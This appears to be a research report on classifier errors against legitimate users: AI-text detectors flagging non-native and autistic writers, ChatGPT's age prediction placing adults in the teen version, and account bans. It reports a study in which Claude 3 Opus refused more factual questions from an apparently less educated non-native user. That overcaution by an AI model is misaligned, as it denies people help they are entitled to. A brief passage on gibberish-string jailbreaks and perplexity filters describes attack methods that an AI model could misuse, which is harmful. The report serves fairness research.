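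The findings on exam monitoring apply least to AI assistants, which don't normally watch users' faces while they type. The nearest equivalent is the selfie that some assistants request as a fallback check, and the skin-colour result is a good reason to test those selfie checks for the same failure.

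## Are non-native and autistic writers misread by classifiers that judge language?

Some software that judges writing flags non-native English speakers far more often than native speakers, but the gap varies widely between products. In a test on more than 40,000 school essays, the most accurate detector had almost no gap. For autistic writers, the gap was about half a percentage point in a test on Reddit posts.

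Most of this evidence concerns *AI-text detectors*, classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Teachers and publishers use them to check other people's writing, and nobody has to pass one to use an AI assistant. They are still relevant because assistants filter what users type, and the detectors show how a classifier can mistake a way of writing for evidence of something else.

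### Why plain prose can look machine-made

A language model reads a text one word at a time and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. *Perplexity* measures how surprising the whole text was to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the text's *n* words. If every word had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10, and at 1 in 50 it would be 50. Language models usually choose likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity is below a cut-off.

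Some detectors also measure *burstiness*, or how much the sentences vary, and treat low burstiness as a sign of AI writing. One way to calculate it is to divide the standard deviation of the sentence lengths by their average. Sentences of 14, 15 and 16 words give 0.07, while sentences of 4, 11 and 30 words have the same average but give 0.90.

Plain or formulaic prose can score low on both measures. Someone writing in a second language may rely on common words and stock phrases, and a student who has learned a fixed pattern for exam essays may write sentences of similar length.

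Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that the underlying problem is that perplexity is only half of a sound test. A sound test would divide the probability that AI would write the text by the probability that a human would. A perplexity detector uses a substitute for the first number and ignores the second, so it can't account for people who also write predictably. Some newer detectors partly correct for this. Binoculars, for example, compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same words. Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing.

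### The TOEFL essays

Concern about non-native writers began with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest, meaning their wording was easier for a language model to predict.

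The two groups differed in age and task as well as first language, so the researchers tested whether word choice was responsible. When they had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more native, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.8%. When they had it simplify the American essays' vocabulary, the rate rose to 56.7%. The TOEFL result is stronger evidence, because the detectors flagged those essays less even though ChatGPT had partly written them. It had also partly written the simplified American essays, so some of the flags on them were arguably correct.

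Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, citing low accuracy, according to *AI for scientific integrity*.

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools and universities, replied with its own research. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is plausible because an average over fewer words is less stable. However, Turnitin was testing its own product, and later research on other detectors found gaps that text length doesn't explain.

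### Larger tests and better detectors

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by students learning English. They estimated how much learning English contributed to each detector's errors after accounting for the essay's length and perplexity and the student's gender, race and economic status. Most detectors flagged English learners' essays more often, but the effect was both statistically significant and sizeable in only four.

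Three of those four were poor at detecting AI. On a benchmark of similar essays, ZipPy and a version of DeTeCtive did no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.26 and 0.48, and Ghostbuster reached only 0.67. A version of BiScope did better, with 0.81. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16 with an AUC of 0.99, gave learners and other students average scores that differed by only 0.001 before any adjustment. Adjusting for perplexity could hide part of the burden on learners, because low perplexity may be why detectors flag them.

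Detectors also flagged non-White learners more often than White learners, but most flagged economically disadvantaged students less often than others. When Stowe and colleagues asked people to judge the essays, the judges showed no significant bias but were right only 45% to 53% of the time. Human review might therefore remove the bias but not the errors. Experience may help, since *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which five people who used language models daily made one error on 300 articles.

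*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), a benchmark from the company that owns Grammarly, which sells writing software, tested four open detectors on student essays at their default cut-offs. If its recall figures give the share of human essays recognised as human, all four detectors misread English learners more often than other students, by 2 to 8 percentage points. On the same reading, three also misread disabled students more often, while ZipPy misread them less often. But *BAID* also reports precision, which would have no useful meaning if, as the paper says, only human-written texts were evaluated. The figures are too unclear to show whether the detectors misread either group more often, and the disability category combines many conditions.

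Commercial tools have had less scrutiny. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three of them on 72 journal abstracts published by 2021, before ChatGPT existed:

| Tool | Native abstracts wrongly flagged | Non-native abstracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% |
| ZeroGPT | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| DetectGPT | 27.8% | 36.1% |

The gaps run in opposite directions and, with 36 abstracts in each group, could easily be due to chance. GPTZero's true rate for non-native authors could still be as high as about 8%. Pratama also classified authors by the country of their institution. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticise a similar method because many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking another language.

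Pratama found a clearer gap after asking ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's AI model, to improve the same abstracts' readability. GPTZero labelled 25% of the improved non-native abstracts as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of the native ones. The other two tools showed no significant difference in average scores. AI had edited the abstracts, so these labels are not ordinary false positives, but "entirely AI-written" was wrong in every case. Non-native authors also have more reason to ask for this kind of help.

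In the 2023 experiment, polishing text with ChatGPT made detectors less likely to flag it. Du and Koga describe the opposite result in a later study of letters to a journal, in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. Writers who follow the advice to use AI to avoid suspicion may therefore be more likely to be flagged.

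### The same manuscript, before and after an editor

Groups of native and non-native writers may differ in more than their English. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing each text with its edited version. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native authors from an English editing company, each paired with a native-speaking editor's revision. The editors were not allowed to use AI to rewrite text. Both versions had the same authors and content, so a change in a detector's score had to come from the wording.

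The researchers ran 13 detectors on these pairs. The table gives results for seven of them on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as human-written.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
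| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing more than halved the share of manuscripts that MAGE flagged, and the more an editor changed, the further MAGE's score fell. Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more manuscripts after editing. A non-native researcher who paid for editing would therefore be less likely to be flagged if a journal used MAGE, but more likely if it used Fast-DetectGPT.

Part of the range from 0% to 100% comes from the researchers' choice of cut-offs. The detectors report results on different scales, so Park and colleagues converted each result to a number between 0 and 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For one detector, which uses the average log-probability of the words, this amounts to flagging any text with a perplexity below about 148. That detector flagged 99.8% of the manuscripts, and it would probably flag most native writing as well, because ordinary prose usually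 has a perplexity well below 148. The absolute rates depend on the cut-offs, as the researchers acknowledge, but the changes in score do not.

The study has no native-speaker comparison group, so it can't show that non-native authors fare worse than native ones. One of the researchers works for the editing company. Some rates also differ between the paper's tables; MAGE flags 16.7% of the originals in one and 21.9% in another. Even so, the opposite effects of editing are hard to explain unless detectors respond to style as well as to who wrote the text.

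### Learners or formal writers?

Smirnov argues that people who write polished, formal prose, including native speakers, are most at risk of being mistaken for AI. One of his detectors, with its cut-off set for a 1% false-positive rate on other human writing, flagged 40% of formal essays by native-speaking students. A stricter cut-off, which still caught 90% of AI text similar to the detector's training data, reduced this to 5.5%. But at the cut-off needed to catch 90% of text from AI models it had not seen, the detector flagged 69% of formal human writing. Smirnov's explanation is that predictability is the main signal that still works on new AI models, so a detector that relies on it will also keep flagging people who write predictably.

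In the same experiments, trained detectors could usually tell English learners' exam essays from AI text. But correcting the grammar of a learner's essay raised its AI score by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for writing that was already fluent.

Results for learners may vary so much partly because a small vocabulary makes a text more predictable while mistakes make it less so, and which effect is stronger depends on the writer and the detector. Results also depend on the native comparison group. Liang and colleagues compared TOEFL candidates with eighth-graders, whose writing is probably less polished than the formal essays in Smirnov's tests.

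The writing task could also explain some of the gap. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* suggests that some apparent differences between groups come from the conditions in which they usually write. Learners may write more often under exam rules, with a set topic and structure. Researchers could test this by having native speakers write the same essays under the same rules.

Smirnov's claim that detectors aren't both fair to formal writers and good at catching text from new AI models may not apply to the best commercial products. GPTZero flagged none of Pratama's 72 human abstracts and caught 97% of the abstracts that new AI models had written. Its makers may have trained it on published abstracts like these, which would make the test easier. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* also cites a 2025 audit in which open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for AI text. One commercial system in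 that audit still worked when the auditors limited its false-positive rate to 0.5%. Smirnov acknowledges that companies can adjust their detectors using formal human writing.

The evidence on dialect also conflicts. Smirnov found almost no wrongful flags on dialect text at a cut-off that caught 90% of familiar AI text. BAID's recall figures seem to show that three of its four detectors misread posts in Singaporean English and African American English more often than posts in standard American English. These posts were short, and many detectors are unreliable on short texts.

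### Autistic writers

Autistic people have reported being falsely accused of using AI, including a professor whose emails someone attributed to a bot. Detectors could plausibly make the same mistake, because diagnostic guides describe some autistic people's language as formal, repetitive or pedantic, which suggests low perplexity. But researchers have also described it as idiosyncratic and full of invented words, which would raise perplexity.

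Chambers and Kelley compared 59,947 Reddit posts, one per user, from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The posts from autism forums were shorter, and the detector was more likely to flag short posts, so they repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

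The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Chambers and Kelley report it as a 50% greater chance of a flag, after accounting for several features of the text.

They inferred autism from the forum, so they suspect that the real gap is larger. Some people in the autism forums were probably not autistic, and some in the general forums probably were. But mislabelling on a plausible scale would not hide a large gap. If 80% of writers in the autism forums and 3% of those elsewhere were autistic, the detector's rates would be about 1.8% for autistic people and 1.2% for others.

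The cause is also unclear. Perplexity and burstiness were about the same in both groups, and if anything slightly higher in the autism forums, so the usual explanation, that detectors flag writing with low perplexity and burstiness, doesn't fit. The two groups' posts may have differed in topic. Some posts written after 2020 may also have been AI-generated, and one group may have used AI more often than the other.

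Results from Reddit may not apply to the essays and emails that lead to accusations. Park and colleagues also used an OpenAI RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 text, and it flagged 93% of their academic manuscripts at the same 0.5 cut-off that Chambers and Kelley used. Formal writing could explain part of the difference between the two studies, but the gap is so large that the teams may also have processed the detector's output differently. The 2019 detector is also a poor guide to newer products. Answering the question would require testing several current detectors on essays by people with a confirmed autism diagnosis.

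Teachers also accuse students of using AI without relying on software. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. The figures don't separate accusations based on a detector from those based on a teacher's own judgement.

### Filters that read prompts

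An assistant's safety filter estimates whether a request asks for something forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. It classifies what the text means rather than who wrote it, so the false-positive rates of AI-text detectors don't apply to it. But both kinds of classifier can rely on wording as a proxy for what the operator wants to detect.

Software that looks for abusive language has misjudged tweets written in African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that the people who labelled several widely used datasets had been more likely to rate these tweets as toxic, and that models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call them offensive. Because the bias came from the labels, adding more examples labelled the same way would not have corrected it.

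Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of invented users in front of factual questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, and under 4% when there was no biography. Most real users don't introduce themselves this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would refuse someone because of their grammar or spelling. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times.

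*Fairness-aware artificial intelligence tutoring for multilingual learners* found no significant difference in the readability of a GPT model's feedback across five groups of learners with different first languages. The reported statistics imply a sample of a few dozen, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Readable feedback can also still be wrong.

In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that software for marking science answers showed no bias against English learners when its training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from learners, but possible bias with about 200. A company could use this result when building a prompt filter, although marking a science answer is a narrower task than recognising a dangerous request.

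Automated attacks on language models sometimes add strings of gibberish to a request, so researchers have proposed blocking prompts with unusually high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. Such a filter could block someone who spells unusually or mixes two languages, whereas a simple AI-text detector is more likely to flag someone who writes plainly. Unusual spelling might also lead an age classifier to underestimate an adult's age.

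Researchers could adapt the editing study to test prompt filters directly. They could write harmless requests in standard English, have English learners and dialect speakers express the same requests in their own words, and compare how often an assistant refuses each version. A gap could also matter legally, because language can be a proxy for national origin. The test should also include requests the assistant ought to refuse, to check that the filter works in every dialect.

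## Does age prediction in chatbots take some adults for minors?

ChatGPT's age prediction puts some adults into the version of the product meant for teenagers. OpenAI acknowledges this, and adults have complained about it, but the company doesn't seem to have published how often it happens. The only error rate that has become public is for the opposite mistake, taking minors for adults. The system may well misjudge adults more often if they write or use ChatGPT in unusual ways, but nobody seems to have tested this.

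### How ChatGPT estimates an age

When OpenAI launched its age-prediction system in January 2026, it listed four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page also lists the general topics of conversation. The company hasn't explained how much each signal counts, which hours or topics suggest a young user, or whether spelling and grammar matter.

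Most adults presumably give an adult date of birth, so when the software takes an adult for a minor, it is usually overriding a true statement. This can happen long after sign-up, when the prediction is updated. The account stays open, and its owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults who verify their age through Persona, an outside company, are exempt from later predictions.

The teen version limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, sexual or violent role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it also steers students who seem to want a quick homework answer towards step-by-step tutoring, and reminds users to take breaks. A novelist writing a violent scene might notice the change at once, while someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes might never do so.

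OpenAI's policy is to choose the safer version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of a user's age, so the number of adults it restricts depends on how sure it has to be. On the figures used below, about one in twelve ChatGPT users is a minor, so with no other evidence, the chance that a given user is a minor is about 8%. If OpenAI required 95% confidence that a user was an adult, it would restrict every account for which it had no other evidence. If it required only 80%, it would restrict none of those accounts. OpenAI hasn't published the threshold it uses.

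### Why OpenAI introduced it

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. Five days later OpenAI announced that it was building an age-prediction system. It admitted that the system would compromise adults' privacy but called this "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

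OpenAI also had a commercial reason for age prediction, because it planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica and needed a way to keep minors out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company's advisory board unanimously opposed the plan, and that OpenAI postponed the mode indefinitely in March 2026. Age prediction went ahead without the adult mode. The teen version launched worldwide on 18 August, with full availability in Australia expected on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

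New laws added to the pressure. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) listed the UK's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243, passed in October 2025, among the rules that age checks on chatbots would have to satisfy. It argued that having users tick a box to confirm their age would not be enough. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and ten of those laws had specific provisions for minors. A White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety, which led several states to concentrate on minors. A provision that applies only to minors gives a company a reason to find out which users are minors, even if the law doesn't specify how.

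Older federal law could instead discourage companies from looking closely at users' ages. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services to get parental consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Services not aimed at children have this duty only if they have "actual knowledge" of the child's age. But some state laws now treat "wilful disregard" of a user's age as knowledge, according to *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira et al., 2026), an audit of chatbots' age checks. Under those laws, ignoring obvious signs that a user is a child is riskier.

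In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta, which also runs a chatbot, to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

All of this pressure comes from harm to minors whom companies failed to protect. An adult wrongly restricted by the system may cancel a subscription, but the mistake is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry. Companies therefore have good reason to misclassify more adults as minors if it means missing fewer actual minors.

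### What other assistants disclose

OpenAI reveals little about its system, and other companies seem to reveal even less. Figueira and colleagues found that Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, had also announced age estimation for under-18s. Neither company gave further details or said whether its system applied to children under 13.

The privacy policies of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all barred children under 13, though Google allowed them to use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts. Yet when Figueira and colleagues posed as children in 720 test chats with the five assistants, none blocked them, even after they gave their age. The researchers ran the tests in December 2025 and January 2026 without logging in, so there was no account history from which to predict an age. The results show a gap between policy and practice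 for anonymous visitors, but the study didn't test ChatGPT's age prediction.

In October 2025, NYU Stern called for outside auditors to test OpenAI's system. When the teen version launched ten months later, Torney and Radesky wrote *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for families. Their list of things nobody outside the company knew included how well the system detects teenagers who gave a false age, but not how often adults end up in the teen version.

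### The 12% figure

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. According to NDTV, this was the rate at one stage of testing, so it may have changed since. OpenAI replied that the system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

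The 12% is the share of minors the system misses, so it doesn't measure how often adults are wrongly flagged. A system with that miss rate might wrongly flag one adult in a thousand or one in five, depending on how well its signals distinguish minors from adults and where OpenAI sets the threshold.

Even for minors, the figure may be less informative than it looks. The system uses the age a user gives as one of its signals, so it can easily catch a teenager who gave their real birthday. If 80% of minors did so and the system caught them all, a miss rate of 12% among all minors would mean that it missed 60% of those who lied.

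OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users in September 2026, and the Journal cited internal estimates that about 100 million were under 18. A rough estimate of how many adults could be taken for minors assumes 1.2 billion users in total, which leaves 1.1 billion adults. If the system still misses 12% of minors, it correctly identifies 88 million. The false-positive rates in the table are also assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range.

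| Assumed share of adults wrongly flagged | Adults in the teen version | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 million | 1% |
| 1% | 11 million | 11% |
| 5% | 55 million | 38% |
| 8% | 88 million | 50% |

Adult users outnumber minors eleven to one, so even a low rate of mistaking adults for minors affects many people. If the system misjudged 1% of adults, it would restrict about as many adults as live in Belgium, although eight of every nine people it flagged would be minors.

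The user totals are also uncertain. OpenAI hasn't explained how it arrived at 100 million minors, and if it used its own age model, the estimate includes that model's errors. Age prediction works on accounts, but some weekly users never log in. Adults who verify their age leave the teen version, so fewer adults would be in it at any moment than the system had ever placed there.

Repeating the prediction increases the share of adults who are misclassified at least once. If each monthly update wrongly moved 0.5% of the adults it had never moved before into the teen version, about 5.8% of adults would have spent some time there after a year.

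### A missed minor and a restricted adult

The case for accepting these errors is strong. JCOTS cites surveys in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and 28% used them almost daily. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fed users' delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. He quotes the pediatrician Jenny Radesky, who explains that teenagers are especially sensitive to chatbots that seem to have feelings, because being understood and belonging are powerfully rewarding at their age. A thirteen-year-old who typed in a false birthday won't ask for the protections, and the child's parents may not know that the protections are missing. An adult in the wrong version can still use ChatGPT for most things, and many can get the full version back by verifying their age, so if one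 of the two has to bear the error, it is reasonable to choose the adult.

JCOTS acknowledges that scientific evidence on minors' use of chatbots is limited but recommends legislating anyway. It argues that governments waited too long for proof about social media and that companies' voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm.

It is harder to decide how many adults it is worth restricting for each additional minor protected. The next table starts with a system that misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 1% of adults, then moves the threshold to catch more minors. As in the earlier threshold example, it assumes that the scores of adults and minors each follow a bell curve with the same spread.

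| Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Extra adults flagged for each extra minor caught |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (12 million) | 1% (11 million) | – |
| 6% (6 million) | 2.6% (28 million) | About 3 |
| 2% (2 million) | 7.4% (81 million) | About 13 |

Many people would accept the first step, since three adults lose some content for each child protected. The second step is more debatable. A better model could reduce both kinds of error, but a company that only moves the threshold will misjudge more and more adults for each additional minor it catches. Fowler asks OpenAI to detect teenagers much faster or to require stronger age checks before giving access. Faster detection means deciding with less evidence, so it will misjudge more adults unless the model improves.

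The benefit also depends on whether the teen version protects its users. For Common Sense Media, Constantin compared ChatGPT's answers on teenagers' accounts before and after the August launch. ChatGPT refused sexual role play in both periods. On prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to need a crisis referral, it encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult in 94% of answers after the launch, up from 87%, but named a crisis hotline in only 23%, down from 33%. The model may also have changed between the two periods, so the launch may not have caused either shift. Still, if the protections are weak, restricting an adult by mistake is harder to justify.

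JCOTS found documented harm among adults as well as minors, and its first recommendation is to reduce extreme harms for all users. A safeguard against encouraging suicide can apply to everyone without age prediction. Age prediction matters most for restrictions that many adults would reasonably object to, such as limits on romantic role play.

None of these arguments for tolerating errors on adults in general would justify errors that fall mainly on one group of them.

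### Which adults might look young?

Each signal OpenAI names could be related to a disability or a first language, though none records either. An adult who is out of work or attends a day centre may be active at different hours from someone with an office job. Adults in basic literacy classes and people doing English exercises ask about schoolwork. Some autistic adults have a lifelong interest in a cartoon or game that most fans discover as children. Privacy-conscious people who delete their accounts and start again have short histories, and OpenAI treats incomplete information as a reason to apply restrictions.

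These signals could also mislead the system about many typical adults. Teachers and parents ask about homework, and nurses on night shifts keep unusual hours. OpenAI would probably notice if its system regularly took these people for children, because there are so many of them, but would be less likely to notice the same error in a small group.

Of the possible signals, writing could most directly affect dyslexic, intellectually disabled and non-native-speaking adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system occasionally uses language analysis, but OpenAI's descriptions don't mention spelling or grammar. The best reason to take this possibility seriously is how Figueira and colleagues built their audit.

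The researchers found no existing collection of children's conversations with chatbots, so they wrote messages that children of different ages might send. They based these on school curricula and age ratings for television shows and video games, and altered the spelling to match the writing level of each age. For example, "I am turning 6 this year" became "i am terning 6 this yer". In 1,050 experiments with five assistants, they sent these messages, and others in standard English from an imagined teenager and an imagined adult, and asked the assistant to guess the user's age.

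The table covers messages that only hinted at the child's age, sent one at a time.

| Age of the imagined child | How the messages were written | Recognised as under 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Heavily misspelled, no capitals | 50% |
| 7 | Some misspellings, no capitals | 16% |
| 9 | Correct spelling, no capitals | 6% |
| 11 | Standard English | 3% |

The assistants recognised children far more often when the spelling was worse. But the topics also changed with age, from *Peppa Pig* and single-digit subtraction to unicellular organisms, so this comparison can't separate the effect of spelling from that of topic.

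In a second experiment, Figueira and colleagues built a prototype chatbot on Google's Gemini 3 model and told it to end the chat if it became confident that the user was under 13, but not to be hasty when the evidence was indirect. When given single messages that only hinted at a child's age, it ended 6 of 72 chats. All six were among the 18 chats in which the imagined user was five, and the researchers attribute the endings to the writing style. They warn that gates like this could burden people who aren't children, and suggest that anyone blocked by mistake should be able to verify their age.

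The assistants in the audit placed the imagined adult in the right age group after 79% of single messages and 99% of the time in longer chats. That adult wrote in standard English about negotiating a salary and cooking dinner for a family of four. The audit didn't include an adult who misspells as many words as the imagined five-year-old, so its results don't show whether age prediction takes some adults for minors.

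The idea that writing level makes some adults look like minors is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies strongly to ChatGPT's account system. That system has to separate seventeen-year-olds from adults, and many seventeen-year-olds spell as well as adults do, so spelling may have little effect on its predictions even if the model uses it. Spelling checkers and dictation remove many errors before users send a message. Adults who are not native speakers use ChatGPT worldwide, so OpenAI's training data for the model probably include many of them. Their mistakes, such as missing articles or unusual word order, also differ from a young child's phonetic spelling.

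The hypothesis that age prediction takes some adults for minors is most plausible for adults with intellectual disabilities, whose spelling, topics and daily routine could all make them seem younger. It is less plausible for autistic adults, many of whom write formally, which might make them seem older.

Researchers could easily test the writing part of the hypothesis by reusing the audit's messages. They would rewrite the salary question with a young child's spelling and the *Peppa Pig* question in standard English, then compare the age guesses with those for the originals. If the assistants guessed a much younger age for the misspelled salary question, spelling alone would be enough to cause a wrong guess. Real messages from dyslexic adults and English learners would make a better test than invented ones.

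### Evidence from real accounts

TechRadar reports that adults, including some paying subscribers, have complained of being put in ChatGPT's teen version since OpenAI began testing age prediction. One Reddit user threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. YouTube's similar system has wrongly caught "countless" adults' accounts, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026), which doesn't give an error rate. These reports confirm that the errors happen, but the complaints TechRadar quotes don't mention whether the writers were disabled or writing in a second language.

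Common Sense Media's test found the opposite problem, with ChatGPT treating apparent minors as adults. Testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and posed as young teenagers. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Constantin reports that ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13. Fowler adds that in one chat, ChatGPT replied with a remark about what people are like "at 13".

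This result shows that ChatGPT can recognise a user's age in conversation without any change to the account. The chatbot and the account classifier are separate enough that the audit's findings about the chatbot's guesses apply only loosely to the classifier's age predictions. The result also suggests that OpenAI doesn't restrict every account with a short history, despite its policy on incomplete information.

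The test is somewhat reassuring for adults, because a week of childish topics didn't trigger a switch, but it involved only a few accounts. If the system relies on patterns that take months to build up, a week-old account would be hard to classify, while an adult who has used ChatGPT for two years would have given it much more data to misinterpret. A system that misses minors can still misclassify adults, because a classifier with weak signals makes both kinds of error.

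OpenAI already has some of the data needed to measure its false positives. Every adult who proves their age after the system moves them to the teen version is a confirmed false positive. Counting them would give a minimum, since some adults never notice the change, refuse to verify their age or are unable to.

Even that count would not show whether the system mistakes adults in a small group for minors more often, because a small group barely changes the overall rate. To find out, OpenAI or an outside auditor would have to recruit adults from each group, get their consent to check how the system had classified their existing accounts, and compare the results with those for other adults.

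## What happens to a legitimate user whose account is flagged?

If OpenAI's software mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult keeps the account and can usually correct the mistake by proving their age. Other flags have more serious consequences. The worst is a permanent ban, which can cut someone off from years of saved chats. The table lists the main triggers that OpenAI and Anthropic name.

| Outcome | Trigger | How the user finds out | Way back |
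|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, or slow or blocked answers | Suspected cyber misuse (OpenAI) | Notice in the product or an error message | Identity check |
| Teen version | Predicted to be under 18 (OpenAI) | Email and a prompt in ChatGPT | Age check |
| Account disabled until the user passes a check | Signs of being under 18 (Anthropic) | Email with a link | Age check |
| Temporary suspension | Signs that a stranger has got into the account (OpenAI) | Email or a failed login | Appeal |
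| Permanent ban | Broken rules, or an unsupported country (both) | Email or a failed login | Appeal |

### A weaker model

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers monitored users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, for signs of hacking and sent suspicious requests to an older model with weaker hacking skills. OpenAI acknowledged that the rerouting could affect security professionals and people whose work resembled theirs, but expected it to affect very little traffic. Users could report a mistake or get the stronger model back by verifying their identity.

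At first these checks applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to judge most requests individually. A wrongly flagged question would then get one weaker answer, whereas an account-level flag affects everything the user asks until they clear it.

OpenAI has since replaced both models but still blocks, slows or reroutes some requests. Companies that build products on its models can temporarily lose access to one while OpenAI reviews their activity. Individuals who do security work can apply for looser limits through its Daybreak programme. They need a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. If the check fails, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain it. OpenAI has apologised for a fault in its verification process that led it to remove approved users from the programme. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting back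 in.

These classifiers mostly judge what someone asks for, so a tremor or a screen reader shouldn't trigger them. But a blind person who asks for a script to get past a CAPTCHA they can't see is making the same request as someone building a bot. Nobody seems to have measured how often such requests get flagged.

### Bans without an explanation

OpenAI may deactivate an account for prohibited content, evading access restrictions, sharing the account, ignoring warnings or failing to complete an identity check. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists creating an account from an unsupported location. OpenAI has a similar rule about unsupported countries, but connecting through VPN servers in different regions doesn't necessarily break it, according to *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

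OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains that the company finds violations by combining classifiers and other automated systems with human review. Its *Our commitment to community safety* adds that a ban may extend to the same user's other accounts. OpenAI therefore has to judge which accounts belong to one person, and it can get that wrong too.

In early November 2026, ChatGPT users, some of whom paid $200 a month, reported losing their accounts without warning. 凤凰网 describes one user whom OpenAI banned for a suspected link to a closed account. The user denied ever having another account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. Another user, who suspected that OpenAI had reacted to the VPN servers they used, had already joined its access programme for security work and protected the account with a physical key. OpenAI gave no general explanation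 for the bans and did not say how many accounts it had banned.

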